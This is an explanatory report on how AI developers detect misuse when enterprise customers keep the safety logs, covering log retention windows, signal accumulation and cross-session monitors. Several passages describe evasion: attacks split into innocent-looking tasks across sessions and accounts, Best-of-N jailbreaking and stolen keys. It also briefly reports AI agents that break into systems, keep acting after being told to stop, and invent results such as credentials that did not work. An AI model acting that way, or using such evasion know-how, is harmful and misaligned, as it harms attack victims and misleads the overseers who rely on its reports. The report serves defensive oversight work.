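# Misuse detection when the customer stores the AI safety logs

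## Why developers keep safety logs and why customers want to hold them

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of large AI models sell businesses access to those models. A bank's software, for example, sends a request (the prompt) to a model running on the servers of the developer or of a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the model returns a response. Developers forbid some uses, such as fraud and cyberattacks. One way they look for forbidden use is to keep prompts and responses for a few weeks and run automated checks on all of them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a system that keeps these records in the business customer's cloud account while the developer's software continues to analyse them. This lets the customer hold text that it may have a duty to keep confidential, but the developer loses some control over the evidence. How much it loses depends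 on who holds the encryption keys, who reads the alerts and what the customer must do about them.

### What a developer stores, and what zero retention leaves out

A monitoring record is a prompt and response, with metadata, that a developer stores to detect misuse. OpenAI calls its records abuse monitoring logs. They may contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and information derived from both, such as classifier outputs.

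A classifier is a model that scores a request, a response or a series of them for signs of misuse. The developer sets a threshold, and its systems block or flag anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more careful attackers but also flags many security engineers doing their jobs. Developers want the text behind a score partly because the score alone rarely shows whether misuse took place.

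By default, OpenAI generates these logs for all use of its API, the interface that connects a customer's software to the models. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or third parties from harm. During this detection window, automated systems can compare today's request with last week's.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that the company does not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Classifiers still run under ZDR, but they judge each interaction separately. One exception is that OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review whatever the customer's contract, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to withdraw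 ZDR on particular models from a particular customer, with written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal compliance and for combating misuse, and it keeps classifier results even where it keeps no text. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, from the consultancy Convective, rightly describes ZDR as one name for several separate promises.

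Under ZDR, a developer has no record of earlier conversations to compare with new ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from an ordinary IT department, but together they may indicate a planned attack. A classifier that processes one conversation at a time can't connect them.

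### From the June rule to the November beta

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with extra safeguards for wider use, and made data retention a condition of using it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company retains prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or later models of similar capability. This changed little for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their traffic, but organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch retention on or do without these models.

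Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, export and download, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic automatically deleted records after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the company was legally required to keep them. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

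Anthropic has since loosened the policy's wording. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version, lists a flag for "potential harm" as one example of what can lead to human review, whereas the June text required potential *serious* harm. A flag is now also enough to exempt a record from the 30-day deletion, and the later version omits the sentence about tools that prevent copying.

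Objections came within a day. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the new terms. The concern was customer data and confidential information. Windows Central pointed out that if Anthropic's systems flagged something, investigators at a rival company might see Microsoft's material. In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that it could damage the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

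OpenAI then declined to follow its competitor. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across related interactions and returns only a narrow signal to OpenAI. The search can run in storage that the customer controls. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that his company had been working on something similar with more than 100 customers. The Stack reported that he wrote that the two firms had arrived at "the same conclusion - and the same solution".

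Anthropic's formal announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, followed on 1 September alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) runs automated analysis over records in the customer's own cloud account and sends the alerts to the customer. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the company as backing away after pushback from enterprises. That description is fair about where the text is stored and who reads it but less accurate about monitoring, because customers on EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can analyse, as The Stack noted, and the 30-day rule stayed in force for ZDR organisations that had not been notified that they were eligible.

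From September until EFS reached them, Anthropic gave eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Those customers could therefore use the company's most capable general-release models without the stored records that Anthropic had called essential a few weeks earlier. Either Anthropic judged the temporary risk tolerable, or commercial pressure outweighed it, or both.

According to Convective, OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November.

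### What regulated customers object to

Anthropic's September announcement contains the fullest statement of the customers' case. It is also a product launch full of endorsements, so it may be selective. But the reasons it gives are specific, and Microsoft's reaction in June suggests that they were not made up for the launch.

The first reason customers want to hold the logs is confidentiality. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules that govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Many of these customers accept that a person should look at a flag before anyone draws conclusions from it, but they want that person to be an employee they have already trained and cleared to see the material. Anthropic's small group of approved reviewers are outsiders under those rules, even if they are well supervised.

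Adding a "trusted data vendor" also creates work for a company, which has to notify all of its own customers, update its contracts with them and meet its internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data. Under a typical clause in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, OpenAI must tell customers when it brings in a new sub-processor (another firm that handles their data), and they have 30 days to object. A software company that has made a similar promise to thousands of clients would have to do the same just to use one AI model. Storing the logs in a cloud account that the company already uses, and that its auditors already know, avoids much of this work.

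Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, on the appeal of the new arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Customers' reasons for holding the logs still allow the developer's software to look for misuse. Enterprises have monitored their own staff for years, and Anthropic found that they wanted help extending the practice to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But those reasons do rule out the developer's employees reading the text, and most of the difficulty with customer-held storage stems from that restriction.

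### Five things a developer needs to be able to do

A monitoring arrangement's value for oversight depends on five abilities. A design can keep some of them while damaging others, so simply calling it "monitored" or "unmonitored" is not much use.

A developer must first be able to *see* misuse, which requires a record of it that the developer's software can read. If the record never reached storage, or the customer has withdrawn the key needed to read it, the developer can't see the misuse or carry out any of the later steps.

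The system must also be able to link Houze's two questions, even if the person asking them uses different sessions, different accounts or accounts at different companies. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no such system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

To *confirm* means to establish that a flagged pattern really is misuse. Anthropic concedes that a person still adds value here, by verifying real cases and clearing false ones. Gogia expected OpenAI's design to shift the burden of investigation from the developer to the customer, who would hold the case while the developer held only the alert.

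To *act* is to block a request, suspend an account, demand an explanation or warn a victim. A developer can cut off a customer based on a score alone, without confirming misuse. But a developer that does this often will cut off innocent hospitals and banks, and one that fears making that mistake will hesitate to act when the misuse is real.

Last, the developer has to *learn* from each attempt so that the next is easier to catch. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a threat report that Anthropic published in September. The report covered an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Someone had to reconstruct that operation before anyone could design a detector for similar ones. EFS limits this kind of learning because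 Anthropic's staff cannot review the conversations and the company does not use them to train classifiers.

### Two baselines

Customer-held storage looks like a loss compared with the ordinary form of the June rule, under which the developer holds 30 days of records and approved staff read what the classifiers flag. (For customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stayed with the cloud provider.) It looks like a gain compared with ZDR before the new systems of 2026, when classifiers screened each request separately and the text was not kept.

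| Ability | Developer holds 30 days of records | Zero retention, each request screened alone |
|---|---|---|
| See | Software can return to any prompt or response in the window | Software examines each request once, as it passes |
| Connect | Across requests, sessions and accounts | At best through leftover classifier results, without the text |
| Confirm | Approved reviewers read flagged conversations | No text remains, unless an exception applies or the customer supplies it |
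| Act | Developer can block or suspend, with evidence to hand | Developer can block or suspend, mostly on scores |
| Learn | Staff can study a case that the classifiers missed at first | Staff have scores and whatever customers choose to report |

Compared with the left-hand column, an arrangement like EFS gives up a good deal, because the developer's staff can no longer confirm a case by reading it and they learn less from it. Compared with the right-hand column, it is a clear improvement, because software can connect requests that it previously had to judge in isolation. Both comparisons are accurate, but the companies naturally prefer the second, and Anthropic presents EFS as the privacy of ZDR with state-of-the-art misuse detection added.

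The right baseline depends on the customer's previous arrangement. If the developer was logging a company's traffic by default and the company then moves its records into its own account, the first baseline applies and oversight has gone down. The second applies to a bank that already had ZDR and would have stayed on an older model or switched to a competitor rather than accept retention. One product can therefore raise oversight of some customers and lower it for others. The overall effect depends on how many customers of each kind adopt it, so eligibility rules matter for safety as well as for business.

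### Four cases

Who the misuser is matters as much as the baseline, because storing logs with the customer gives the customer a role in detecting misuse, and some customers can be trusted with that role more than others.

The first case is an honest customer whose credentials are stolen. A thief finds the secret key that identifies the company's software to the API and uses it to run attacks in the company's name and at its expense. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved enterprise credentials, and that such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The customer is the victim here and wants to know, so its security team is the right recipient for an alert, provided that someone there reads it promptly and the thief has not also got into the storage account.

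A malicious employee at an honest organisation is harder to detect because they have legitimate access to the model, know how colleagues work and may know who handles the alerts. In a small company, the employee might handle the alerts themselves or set the rules for deleting the records.

When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, there is no human culprit. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits software vulnerabilities to get into internal databases or external systems without authorisation, and OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. A customer will usually want to hear about damage to its own databases. If its agent has broken into another company's systems, the customer is less certain to report it, because its lawyers may see the alert as evidence of liability.

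In the fourth case, the organisation itself is misusing the AI. It might be a front company or a real business with a criminal sideline. It owns the storage, controls the keys, receives the alerts and appoints the reviewer, so any safeguard that relies on informing the customer would alert the suspect. Without the customer's help, the developer has only the classifiers that run on each request, any signal that reaches its own staff and the power to cut off access. Eligibility checks may keep out many such organisations, but a company can pass them honestly and begin misusing the AI a year later.

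## Working out what detection needs from stored records

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a developer will miss the most careful misuse unless it keeps some records for a while. Anthropic wrote in September that it has to store data "for a meaningful period of time" to compare activity across time and accounts. Axios reported that OpenAI also needs some context over time. Neither company specified a number of days in these statements, and Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic uses a 30-day window but doesn't argue for 30 days in particular.

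How long records need to be kept depends on how the developer uses them. The four main uses differ most in whether they need the text itself, which customers want to store themselves, or only scores and metadata, which a developer might keep without the text.

| Use | What someone must keep | For how long | Text or metadata? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up weak signals | A score for each request and a stable account identifier | Days to weeks, depending on how informative the scores are | Scores can be enough, but text helps when requests matter in combination |
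| Linking sessions and accounts | Login, payment, device and network details, plus some summary of each session | At least as long as a campaign lasts, which was three weeks to a month in two recent cases | Metadata to recognise the same person, content to recognise the same project |
| Human investigation | Whole conversations, including what the model's tools returned | The detection window plus the length of the investigation | Text |
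| Searching old records for a new threat | The original text, or details extracted from it | Until somebody learns of the threat, which can take months | Mostly text |

### How long weak signals take to add up

Some requests are slightly more common among people who misuse a model than among everyone else. A single such request is very weak evidence of misuse, but a detector that keeps a record of them can combine the evidence using Bayes' rule.

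Suppose an account's prior probability of misuse is 1 in 100,000, and each suspicious request has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning that a misuser is 1.5 times as likely to send it as an ordinary user is. Each such request multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.5, so after n requests the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 99,999. Misuse becomes more likely than not at the 29th request, because 1.5²⁹ is about 128,000. An account that sends two suspicious requests a day reaches that point on day 15.

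| Days at two suspicious requests a day | Requests in memory | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 14 | 28 | 46% |
| 15 | 29 or 30 | Over 50% |
| 30 | 60 | Over 99.99% |

A detector with a 7-day window never holds more than 14 of these requests, so its estimate stays at about 0.3% however long the misuse continues. With a 30-day window, the estimate passes 50% in the middle of the month.

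These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the classifier gave each suspicious request a ratio of 3, eleven requests would be enough, and a 7-day window would be long enough to collect them. At a ratio of 1.2, the detector would need 64 requests, or 32 days, and a 30-day window would reach at most 36%. A better classifier can therefore make up for a shorter window, and the arithmetic gives no particular reason to choose 30 days.

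The calculation also makes the detector look better than it is, because it ignores the harmless-looking requests in between. Suppose that 3% of a misuser's requests look suspicious, against 2% of everyone else's, which gives the ratio of 1.5. A misuser who sends two suspicious requests a day also sends about 65 that look harmless, and each of those lowers the odds of misuse by about 1%. Reaching a probability of one half then takes about 78 days, or 14 days if the rates are 3% and 1%.

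Multiplying the ratios assumes that one suspicious request doesn't make another more likely, both among misusers and among ordinary users. In practice it usually does. A security engineer who tests a company's defences will send suspicious requests all month for a single innocent reason, and the formula would rate that engineer as almost certainly a misuser. If requests come in groups of five and each group amounts to one piece of evidence, the 60 requests in a 30-day window count as only 12 pieces of evidence. The probability of misuse is then 0.13%, and reaching 50% would take 145 requests over 73 days.

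Dependence between requests can also strengthen the evidence. A copy of a login page and a draft password-reset email are each ordinary requests, but an account that has asked for both may be assembling a phishing kit. The pair is stronger evidence of misuse than the product of their two weak scores would indicate, and a detector can pick this up only if it has information about what the requests contained.

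### Whether scores are enough

A running total of each account's scores takes very little storage and contains no text, so a developer could keep it indefinitely. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR. The value of customer-held storage therefore depends on how much better a detector works with more detailed records than with a total.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a small memory of text. For each simulated user, they took a history of 10 to 400 prompts, kept the 30 that a classifier had scored as most harmful, and had a model read those together. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The memory raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a much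 smaller model they had trained for the task. Keeping text helped most when the model reading it could reason about how the prompts were related, and today's models are much better at that than Llama-3-70B.

However, a detector may not need to keep the text after reading it. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts with an expert-written list of the components that particular attacks require, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components the user has obtained. The detector stores only these yes-or-no marks, combines them across sessions, and flags a user who has collected enough components of any one attack.

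Three detectors were tested on 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and harmless use. Judging each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. Rereading the 20 most suspicious messages from across all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, and the running inventory caught 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct. Both kinds of memory did far better than none, but the gap between them is too small to show which is better.

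This kind of inventory would suit customers who object to a developer holding their conversations. The developer's software would still have to read each session once, but afterwards it could keep a row of marks and leave the text with the customer. The method works only if someone has described the attack in advance. Isak and Dressman's list covered both kinds of attack they tested.

Memory also helps within a single conversation, though less. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that monitors that could see earlier messages had higher AUC than those that couldn't on all nine models they compared, by 0.033 to 0.089. They also checked whether a monitor's first flag came after the AI agent's first harmful step but before the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. In attacks split into innocent-looking steps, the median interval was only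 ten messages, and all the monitors were poor at flagging within it. An agent can send ten messages in minutes, so software that analyses stored records hours later may identify the attacker correctly but will be too late to prevent that attack.

Keeping every record doesn't guarantee better detection either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested detectors on 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions. A detector that judged sessions separately caught 14, and one that read the complete log in a single pass caught 13, even though the log was well within what the model could read at once. A detector that kept only the 50 most telling fragments caught 19. The test was small and used one family of models with unpolished prompts, so a difference of five or six attacks is suggestive at most. The result does fit Isak and Dressman's finding that a detector benefits from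 a well-chosen memory and doesn't need a large one, so the case for keeping a complete archive has to rest on other uses.

Detecting Best-of-N jailbreaking, a technique published in 2024 that Anthropic cited in explaining its 30-day rule, needs even less stored data. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and Best-of-N means sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. If each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance, at least one of 300 independent attempts would succeed about 78% of the time. A detector that keeps no record of earlier requests would treat the 300 attempts as unrelated. To catch the pattern, it only has to find many near-copies from one source, which it can do by comparing embeddings of the prompts (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Automated attempts can follow one another quickly, so keeping the embeddings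 for a day would often be enough. The example therefore supports keeping some record of requests, but only weakly supports keeping their text for 30 days.

### Linking sessions and accounts

So far we have assumed that the detector knows which requests belong together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assumed that the developer could trace every prompt to one user, and Isak and Dressman combined sessions under one user ID. But misusers sometimes spread their requests across accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes one person in Bangladesh who ran an automated fake-news operation through 29 accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest connecting accounts through payment details, device characteristics, login tokens or network addresses, although they have not tested how well this works. All of these are metadata, so a developer could use them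 without storing any conversations.

Stolen credentials create the opposite problem, because two people are using one identity. Anthropic describes criminals who ran attacks with a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Separating the thief from the owner requires a record, from before the theft, of when the owner's requests normally arrive, where they come from, how many there are and what sort of work they are for. With a 7-day window, the thief's activity would be part of the account's "normal" behaviour after a week. A 30-day window would have covered the start of the three-week case but only just the start of the month-long one. A developer could keep a statistical profile of each account for longer, and much of that profile would be metadata.

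Metadata is less useful when separate accounts have nothing in common except the project they are working on. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that links accounts by content. It scores each request for suspicion, turns the request into an embedding, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads the group's most suspicious conversations together. About 99% of requests never reach that slow final step.

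The researchers divided simulated cyberattacks among several accounts and hid them in harmless traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their detector, which had memory across conversations, caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read conversations one at a time caught 55% at the same rate of wrongful refusals. To catch 85% of attacks, the detector with memory had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the one without memory 9%. In a two-month exercise in which six people tried to beat the system, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompts across sessions.

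The gain is real but modest, and the researchers report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Misuse was also a thousand times more common in their 100-to-1 mixture than in the worked example above. At a million conversations a day, a 1.47% error rate would mean refusing 14,700 innocent ones. The design also requires text from many accounts to be readable in one place, which is harder to arrange if the accounts belong to different customers who each hold their own logs.

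### What Anthropic's cases show

Anthropic's argument for keeping records relies on both benchmarks and real attacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account of the best-known attack, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Their software broke each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the software carried results from one session to the next over several days.

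Anthropic wrote that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which supports the idea that evidence accumulates. But some of that evidence was metadata. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no human could do by hand. It also sent the model far more data than it got back as text, from which Anthropic inferred that the model was analysing stolen material. A check on volume and timing might have raised the first alert without comparing content across sessions.

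Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts were involved, how long the campaign had run before the alert, or how far back the useful records went. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say Anthropic found the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's own report doesn't explain the detection in that much detail. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the detector needed one day of records, seven days or 30.

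The extortion campaign that Anthropic identified in June 2025 and made public that August is even less informative on this point. Anthropic cites it, along with the espionage case, as something its classifiers can find only by looking across many requests, but the case doesn't show that a detector reading one session at a time would have missed the attacks. The attacker got into victims' networks through compromised VPNs (private remote connections), and people directed the operation throughout. The case does show that criminals were using AI for multi-step attacks well before the Mythos-class models existed.

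The most recent case is the operation against roughly 50 organisations that Pogorelec used to illustrate the need for monitoring across requests. The operators were Chinese speakers, two of whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates. They saved stolen credentials, target lists and standing instructions so that each new session could resume with what earlier ones had gathered. They took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

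The campaign clearly spanned many sessions, but the saved files may have made it easier to catch within one. If a session began by loading a list of targets and stolen passwords, a detector reading it from the start could have found a lot of incriminating material in one place. Anthropic did not publish what alerted it to the campaign, how many accounts the group used or how long the group operated before Anthropic banned it.

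These cases also help to justify Anthropic's rule making retention compulsory for Fable and Mythos, but none of the cyberattacks in the September report used those models. All the misuse in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of distillation (using a model's outputs to train a rival). The newer models' other safeguards may have been working, or attackers may not yet have turned to those models. A threat report can only include operations that the company found, so it provides little evidence about those that a longer window or richer records would have caught.

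The benchmarks and the cases together strongly support keeping some memory across sessions. The benchmarks measure how much that memory helps against simulated attacks, and the cases confirm that real attackers work across sessions and accounts. Neither shows that 30 days is the right length for that memory.

### Human investigation

Investigating an alert takes more than scores and summaries. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying organisations that had been attacked. Request rates could show that a machine was doing the work, but not whose network it was attacking or whether it had got in.

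The records have to include what the model's tools returned as well as what the model wrote. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its success during the campaign and sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Someone who read only Claude's replies might have warned the wrong organisations. The output of a scan or a login attempt is better evidence, and an agent normally receives that output as part of the model's input. A storage system that saved only the user's instructions and the final answers would lose this output.

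AI can do some of the reading. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse what they called enormous amounts of data. An automated first pass could run on records that stay in a customer's account, but a person would still have to check the conclusions before telling a company that someone had broken into it.

Under a rolling window, records also keep expiring during an investigation. Suppose an alert arrives on day 25 of a campaign and the investigation lasts ten days, as it did in 2025. By the end, a strict 30-day rule would have deleted the first five days of evidence, which may include how the attacker got started. Anthropic's June policy avoided this by exempting records that were part of a safety investigation. Any arrangement needs a similar exemption, so that an alert stops the deletion of the records behind it, and of earlier records from the same account, until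 somebody closes the case.

### Searching old records after learning of a new threat

Sometimes the first alert comes from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT, a group that investigates such networks. It found another in Kenya after OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its own platform. In a Malaysian case, Anthropic's own systems found the account, and investigators used web domains, server addresses and other details from it to map the rest of the operation. In each case, Anthropic knew what to look for only after the activity had begun.

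The original text is the hardest record to replace here. A score reflects what the classifier could recognise when it ran. An inventory like Isak and Dressman's contains only the components that experts had already listed, so if they add a new type of attack later, the old marks can't be used to find it in earlier conversations. With the text, a developer can run the new detector over old conversations and find misuse that the previous version classified as harmless.

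Logs need to be kept for at least as long as it takes to discover the misuse, which can easily exceed 30 days. In one case from the September report, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude while amplifying false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the disruption came at least two months after the election. By then, a log that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost those conversations unless an earlier flag had preserved them. This may have been a consumer account, to which the retention rules for business customers don't apply.

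A developer could compromise by keeping the text briefly and a searchable index for longer. The index might contain domain names, file names, network addresses and embeddings, which help investigators connect accounts. It would reveal less than full conversations, though a bank might still object to its internal file names leaving its control. Investigators could also search the index only for the kinds of detail that the developer had thought to extract.

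If the misuse is still going on when a tip arrives, 30 days of text will usually contain enough recent activity to justify banning the account. That text won't identify people the account harmed two months earlier, so nobody will know to warn them.

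## How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards handles the records

Suppose a bank buys access to Claude Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic and turns on everything EFS offers. An engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a payment service keeps failing, and the agent sends the model a prompt containing source code and part of a server log. By the time the bank deletes that prompt, Anthropic's software will have read it at least twice, but no Anthropic employee will have read it if the arrangement works as described.

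### From submission to deletion

The prompt goes first to Anthropic's servers, because the model has to read it to answer. Real-time classifiers screen it there. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy for the Fable and Mythos models, these classifiers apply to all traffic, whatever a customer has arranged for its stored data. EFS keeps this screening and adds a second layer of monitoring.

The prompt and the response then go to storage in the bank's own cloud account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls these monitoring records Sealed Safety Data. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's article *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the information reaches the customer's storage. That wording allows for a temporary copy before the transfer finishes, presumably a brief one unless something goes wrong.

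Anthropic's automated systems later analyse a rolling window of the stored records together. According to Anthropic, the systems look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the bank's credentials.

This analysis probably doesn't all happen inside the bank's account. Customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider for moving data out ("data egress"), which suggests that in at least some deployments the records are sent to the software that reads them. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement said its logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". That may be right, but a customer who turns on EFS is agreeing to have its logs sent to Anthropic's monitoring software.

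If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Engineers use the same phrase differently, for a documented argument that a system is safe. Pogorelec reports that the file contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security team can collect the file from cloud storage or request it through an API, and can feed it into the system they already use to gather alerts from other software.

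Because the alerts leave out the conversation text, the bank can share them among its security staff without sharing confidential code or legal advice. But a reviewer has to find and read the conversation in the bank's storage to learn whether the agent was repairing the payment service or attacking it.

The bank administers the storage, so it also controls deletion.

| Stage | Where the text is | Whose software handles it | Who can read the text |
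|---|---|---|---|
| Answering and screening | Anthropic's servers, temporarily | Anthropic's | No Anthropic staff |
| Storage | The bank's cloud account | The cloud provider's | Staff whom the bank authorises |
| Rolling analysis | The bank's account, and probably Anthropic's servers during the analysis | Anthropic's | No Anthropic staff |
| Safety Case | Still in the bank's account, because the case omits it | Anthropic's creates the case, and the bank's tools receive it | The bank's reviewers |
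| Deletion | Nowhere, unless the bank has made other copies | The bank's or its cloud provider's | Nobody |

### Three separate controls

The bank in this example turned on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review, but Anthropic made each of these opt-in. You therefore can't tell who holds a company's records, or who may read them, just from knowing that it uses EFS.

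With customer-owned storage, the records are kept in the customer's account with Amazon or Google. Anthropic also promised support for Microsoft's cloud, but Pogorelec reported that when the beta opened, EFS was not yet available on Microsoft Foundry, the service through which Microsoft sells Claude.

A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer creates in its cloud provider's key service and that Anthropic must use to handle the data. Anthropic says in its general description of these keys that the cloud provider's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with them. The bank could use the log to check how often Anthropic's software used the key, but not what the software did with the text afterwards. The bank can also withdraw the key, but doing so would stop the monitoring too.

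Under fully automated review, Anthropic's staff do not review the records. Anthropic's API documentation lists "Anthropic Human Review off" as a condition separate from EFS storage, so a customer can apparently bar Anthropic's staff from reading its records without moving them.

Storing records in a customer's account doesn't by itself prevent a developer from confirming misuse. The customer could still let approved Anthropic staff read flagged conversations, which would preserve much more of the developer's oversight. Regulated customers, however, asked that Anthropic staff not have that access.

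### What customers pay and give up

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. The cloud provider bills the customer for storage, for reading and writing records, and for moving data out. That bill depends heavily on how the analysis works. A company that sends a million requests a day, averaging 50 kilobytes each, would accumulate 1.5 terabytes in 30 days. Software that read each record once would read 1.5 terabytes a month, but software that reread all 30 days of records every night would read 45 terabytes. Agents often send much longer prompts, which would increase these volumes, so a customer should ask how often the software rereads the records.

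Customers may spend more on staff than on storage. Help Net Security pointed out that the customer is now responsible for the alert queue and has to find people to work through it.

Under EFS, prices, rate limits and model behaviour stay the same, but some features stop working. Anthropic doesn't accept new jobs for its batch service, which processes large sets of requests in the background and keeps data for 29 days. Customers also can't run sessions on its hosted service for agents. On the Fable and Mythos models, using a customer-managed key also disables structured outputs, which force the model's answer into a fixed format.

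Other features keep working, but the arrangement doesn't cover them. If the bank's engineer uploads a document through Anthropic's file service, the document stays on Anthropic's servers until someone deletes it or it expires. Data from the tool that lets the model run code can stay there for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a bank that wants all its text in its own account has to control which features its developers use.

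Under EFS, Anthropic also can't use the conversations to train its classifiers. It had already promised never to train models on business customers' data without their explicit permission. If the software wrongly flags a hundred security engineers at the bank, Anthropic can't use their conversations to train the classifier to distinguish security work from misuse. It has to improve the classifier with other data, such as simulated attacks.

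### Amazon and Google run their own versions

A customer can also use Claude through a cloud provider, whose software may then do the monitoring. Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers. Pogorelec reports that when a bank uses EFS there, AWS operates the safeguards and all the data stays within AWS. Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages.

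The product names make it easy to mistake which company processes the data. AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, and Google customers can buy a version of Claude that Anthropic manages. Anthropic processes the data itself in both. Two banks could therefore use the same model through the same cloud provider and have different companies monitoring them.

For customers outside EFS, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in early November provided by default for all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic to be kept for up to 30 days, and AWS staff could review what a classifier had flagged. AWS's *Data retention* allows broader review. Customers must choose a setting called "aws_review" before using these models, and AWS may then review any of the retained requests. If a customer has chosen zero retention instead, Bedrock blocks the request.

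AWS doesn't pass the retained text to Anthropic. Under the original plan in June, AWS told customers to select a mode that allowed it to share their data with model providers. It now treats that mode as a legacy setting and doesn't use the permission.

Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for every version of Fable and Mythos and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Authorised Google employees may assess the prompts and responses that its systems flag. A customer's own encryption keys don't protect these logs.

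| Default for Fable traffic | Direct from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Google-managed Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept | All prompts and responses | All prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
| Period | 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | AWS staff | Google staff |
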